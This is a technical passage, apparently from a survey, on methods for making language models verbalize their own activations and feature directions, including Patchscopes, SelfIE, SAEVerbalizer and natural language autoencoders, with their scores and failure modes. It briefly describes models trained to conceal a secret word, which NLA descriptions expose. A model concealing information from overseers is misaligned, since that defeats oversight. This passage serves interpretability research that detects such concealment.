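An agent that writes its own test sentences still infers a label from how the unit responds to text, so it can miss any behavior its sentences don't trigger. Several methods instead use the direction itself, which is a list of numbers in the same format as those a language model's layers pass to one another. They insert this list into a language model and have the model describe it. These methods don't search for a unit's top examples, so a narrow text collection can't directly skew their labels, as it could with BERT's neurons.

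### Asking what "X" means

The simplest version needs no training. A researcher writes a prompt such as 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?', replaces the numbers for "X" in an early layer with the direction, and lets the model complete the sentence 'The meaning of the word "X" is'. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe the general form in *Patchscopes*, where numbers from any layer can go into a different prompt, or even a different model. When they took the numbers for the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander.

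Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, noticed that the model tends to keep writing. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the inserted numbers may contain all of that, or only Mount Everest, with the rest being what a language model would write next anyway. They therefore score each word of the answer:

relevancy = P(word | earlier words, inserted numbers) − P(word | earlier words)

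Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the inserted numbers and 0.01 without them, while "attraction" has 0.80 and 0.79. "Everest" scores 0.89, so it comes from the insertion, while "attraction" scores 0.01 because the words before it were enough to predict it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly warn that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the answer may go beyond what the inserted numbers store.

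Both studies looked at activations from particular texts. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) instead applied the method to the features of Gemma 2B, a small model. They found that the answer depends heavily on the number by which the feature's direction is multiplied when it is inserted. When the number was too small, the answers contradicted one another, and when it was too large, they were so generic that they were little more than a definition of "word". The best number varies from feature to feature.

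They tried 32 strengths per feature, and a language model judged that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's for about half of the features. They examined 100 of the disagreements by hand. When they accepted labels that described the right concept without naming the exact word a feature fires on, only the new label was right in 33 cases and only Neuronpedia's in 9. Under a stricter rule, the counts were 20 and 21. That is respectable for a small model that saw no examples, but Neuronpedia's labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few top examples.

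Features that respond to spelling were particularly hard to label. One fires on words that begin with "Char", but its labels included "a give or gift", presumably from "charity", and a reader couldn't infer the letters from that. Prompting the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it helped somewhat.

### Training on existing labels

A little training makes the method much more reliable. The training data are directions paired with labels, mostly ones that language models had written from top examples. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and learned only how to adjust a direction v before inserting it:

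f(v) = αv + b

α is a single number and b is a list of numbers as long as v, which makes 4,097 numbers in total for Llama 3.1 8B. About 85% of the improvement comes from b, although it is the same for every feature and so can't contain information about any particular one. Apparently the unchanged model could already interpret many directions and mainly needed a fixed correction to its input.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to label its own features, using Neuronpedia's labels as training data. On features not seen in training, a judge model gave its labels 76 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's. Without this training, the model scored 40, even with the best of five strengths. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the trained model was doing more than reusing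 labels from similar features.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained only the later layers. Their main version labels features from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B:

1. Take the feature's direction, the d that it contributes to the autoencoder's sum, and scale it to length 1.
2. Run a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" as far as layer 16. At the last four tokens, add the direction, at a fifth of the average length of the activations there.
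3. Let the remaining layers process the result and write a label of at most 15 tokens.

Training changes the layers after layer 16 and the model's final step. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the directions keep their meaning in the space where the autoencoder found them.

The training labels come from Neuronpedia. Meng and colleagues first checked their quality on 200 random features from an autoencoder for layer 31. For 155 of them, the top examples showed no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The sample covers a single layer, but the result explains why they filtered the labels before training. They had a language model compare each label with the feature's top examples, and kept the label only if the examples were consistent and the label was specific and fitted at least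 seven of the eight. This left up to 48,000 labels.

The table shows how often a judge model found that SAEVerbalizer's label for an unseen feature agreed with Neuronpedia's. The judge was lenient and accepted broader terms, narrower terms and closely associated concepts. All the test features passed the filter, and those in the last two columns passed a stricter version. "Early" features come first in the autoencoder's list, and its training prioritizes them in reconstruction.

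| Version | Ordinary filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, early features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Trained on 1,500 labels | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| Trained on 48,000 labels | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| The same, on another autoencoder's features | 64.4% | 65.9% | 56.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1,500 labels. The last row is for a second autoencoder from the same layer, which needed no further training. Agreement was lower in later layers and much lower in smaller models. In a late layer of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, 48,000 training labels gave only 5.5% to 10% agreement. The untrained model's scores apply to one prompt and one strength, with the insertion at layer 16, so they don't show that the placeholder method rarely works.

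Training the 27B version took about two hours on four graphics processors. Labeling a feature then takes one short prompt, without the passages that EleutherAI's pipeline collects for each feature. Testing the label, the more expensive step, still requires text that activates the feature. Training also requires an initial set of labels from another source.

### Does the student copy the teacher's mistakes?

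Training rewards a verbalizer for reproducing the label it is given, even when the label is wrong. Random errors should largely cancel out, because nothing about a direction predicts them. Systematic errors are more worrying because a verbalizer can learn to repeat them, for example if labels based on top examples are regularly too broad or omit what a feature does to the model's output. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may inherit such errors.

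A trained model's labels are sometimes better than the ones it learned from. One feature fires most strongly on the word "forever" in all kinds of text. Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever". Meng and colleagues hand-picked this example, but Li and colleagues also found that their trained model's labels had slightly higher simulation scores than Neuronpedia's (45.1 against 43.3, out of 100). Pepper and colleagues report a larger gain on a test in which a model writes text from each label. For Llama 3.3 70B, 70% of the texts written from the trained model's labels activated the feature, compared with 50% for the labels used in training. However, this kind of test favours narrow labels. On detection, their best adapter for Llama 3.1 8B only tied with the labels it had learned from.

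SAEVerbalizer's agreement scores don't show whether its labels are correct, because a label that repeats Neuronpedia's mistake counts as a success and one that corrects it may count as a failure. The filter also removed features like the 155 with no coherent pattern, so we don't know what the verbalizer writes for most of the autoencoder. Its training doesn't teach it to decline to label a feature. When Meng and colleagues inserted directions backwards, which the autoencoder never does, they still got fluent labels, such as "lesson plan" for the reverse of "lessons learned".

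### Rebuilding an activation from its description

One way to avoid inheriting errors from labels is to train without labels for units. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) work on an activation vector, the whole list of numbers that a layer computes for one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, gets the vector at a placeholder token and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and has to produce the original vector. If x is the vector and x̂ the reconstruction, the score is

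variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average vector. If always guessing x̄ gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the score is 0.70. For each vector, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training reinforces those that lead to a smaller error. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to get closer to x from the same descriptions.

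This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Both halves of the NLA therefore now train first on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This warm start gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which further training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

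An NLA's description covers one vector in one context, whereas a label makes a claim about a unit in every text where it fires. In the autoencoder's sum x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, an NLA describes x and a label describes one of the d's. For example, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," from a rhyming couplet. At the end of the line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, the upcoming rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had captured a plan, but the description doesn't identify a unit for rabbits or show when one would fire.

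### Why a false description can score well

The reconstructor can rebuild a vector from false text, as long as the text distinguishes that vector from others. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a particular Korean king whenever a passage concerns his dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that the name means "Korean court history" and rebuild the vector well, even if the passage never mentions the king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its central objection: accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify a vector, not that it describes the vector correctly.

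A 2026 experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows that an NLA can reconstruct vectors well without describing the text accurately. The researchers told Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as a normally trained one (70%), but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims about the text as true. For the normal NLA, the figure was 7.6%, down from 21% before the main training. The false summaries may have worked partly because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, explained 67% of the variance, so a few accurate words may account for most of the reconstruction.

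Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate, but far from reliable. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text are true, compared with 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training slightly favours true claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since repeated claims are more often true. These checks all concern claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

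The descriptions are still informative. On five tests where the researchers knew what a vector should contain, scores rose during training, although one rose only from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, which makes a hidden code between the autoencoder's two halves unlikely. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B predict a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

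In the same study, every test improved over the first 100 training steps, but some then got worse even as the reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made descriptions more accurate, while doing so throughout training made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that the reconstructor models the whole range of vectors that would fit a description instead of guessing one. This slowed the growth of false claims.

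The other main limitation is the amount of computation required. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From descriptions to labels

Ten days after Anthropic published the method, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reported that Neuronpedia had tried giving Gemma's verbalizer feature directions instead of activation vectors, and that some of the results were passable labels. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works. A feature's direction is only one term of the sum that makes up x, but the verbalizer had been trained on whole vectors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural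 Language Autoencoders*, give some evidence that NLAs can work on other kinds of vector. They took models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

Lin and Chanin also tried using NLAs to score existing labels. In one method, they used the reconstructor to turn a label into a vector and compared that vector with the feature's direction. This worked poorly, perhaps because the reconstructor was trained on long descriptions, not labels of a few words. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's text worked somewhat better, especially when they used only the last paragraph of that text, but they report no measurements.

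A later forum post avoided giving the NLA unfamiliar vectors by going back to top examples. For each of 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B, the researcher took the five texts that activated it most strongly, cut each one off at its most strongly activating token, and had an NLA describe the activation vector at that token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then summarised the five descriptions as a label. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the five texts, in EleutherAI's format. Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. On an embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer to passages that don't activate the feature than to passages that do.

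We can learn little from this about which kind of evidence is better, because the features may have had no pattern to find. For example, one feature's top three texts are about selling on the website Redbubble. The label from the texts names Redbubble, and the label from the NLA descriptions mentions guides to selling online. But the test used the examples ranked sixth to fifteenth, which include notes on a software bug and an article about an Indian bandit that neither label covers. Meng and colleagues had found no coherent pattern for 77.5% of the features in another layer of the same model. A better test would first select features whose examples people can tell apart from other texts, as in Paulo and Belrose's intruder task.

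Labels from the texts tended to name particular words or suffixes, while labels from the descriptions often concerned syntax, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion". Some of these syntax labels may describe the procedure rather than the feature, because the researcher had truncated every text and Anthropic's warm start prompts Claude to say what must come next after a text breaks off.
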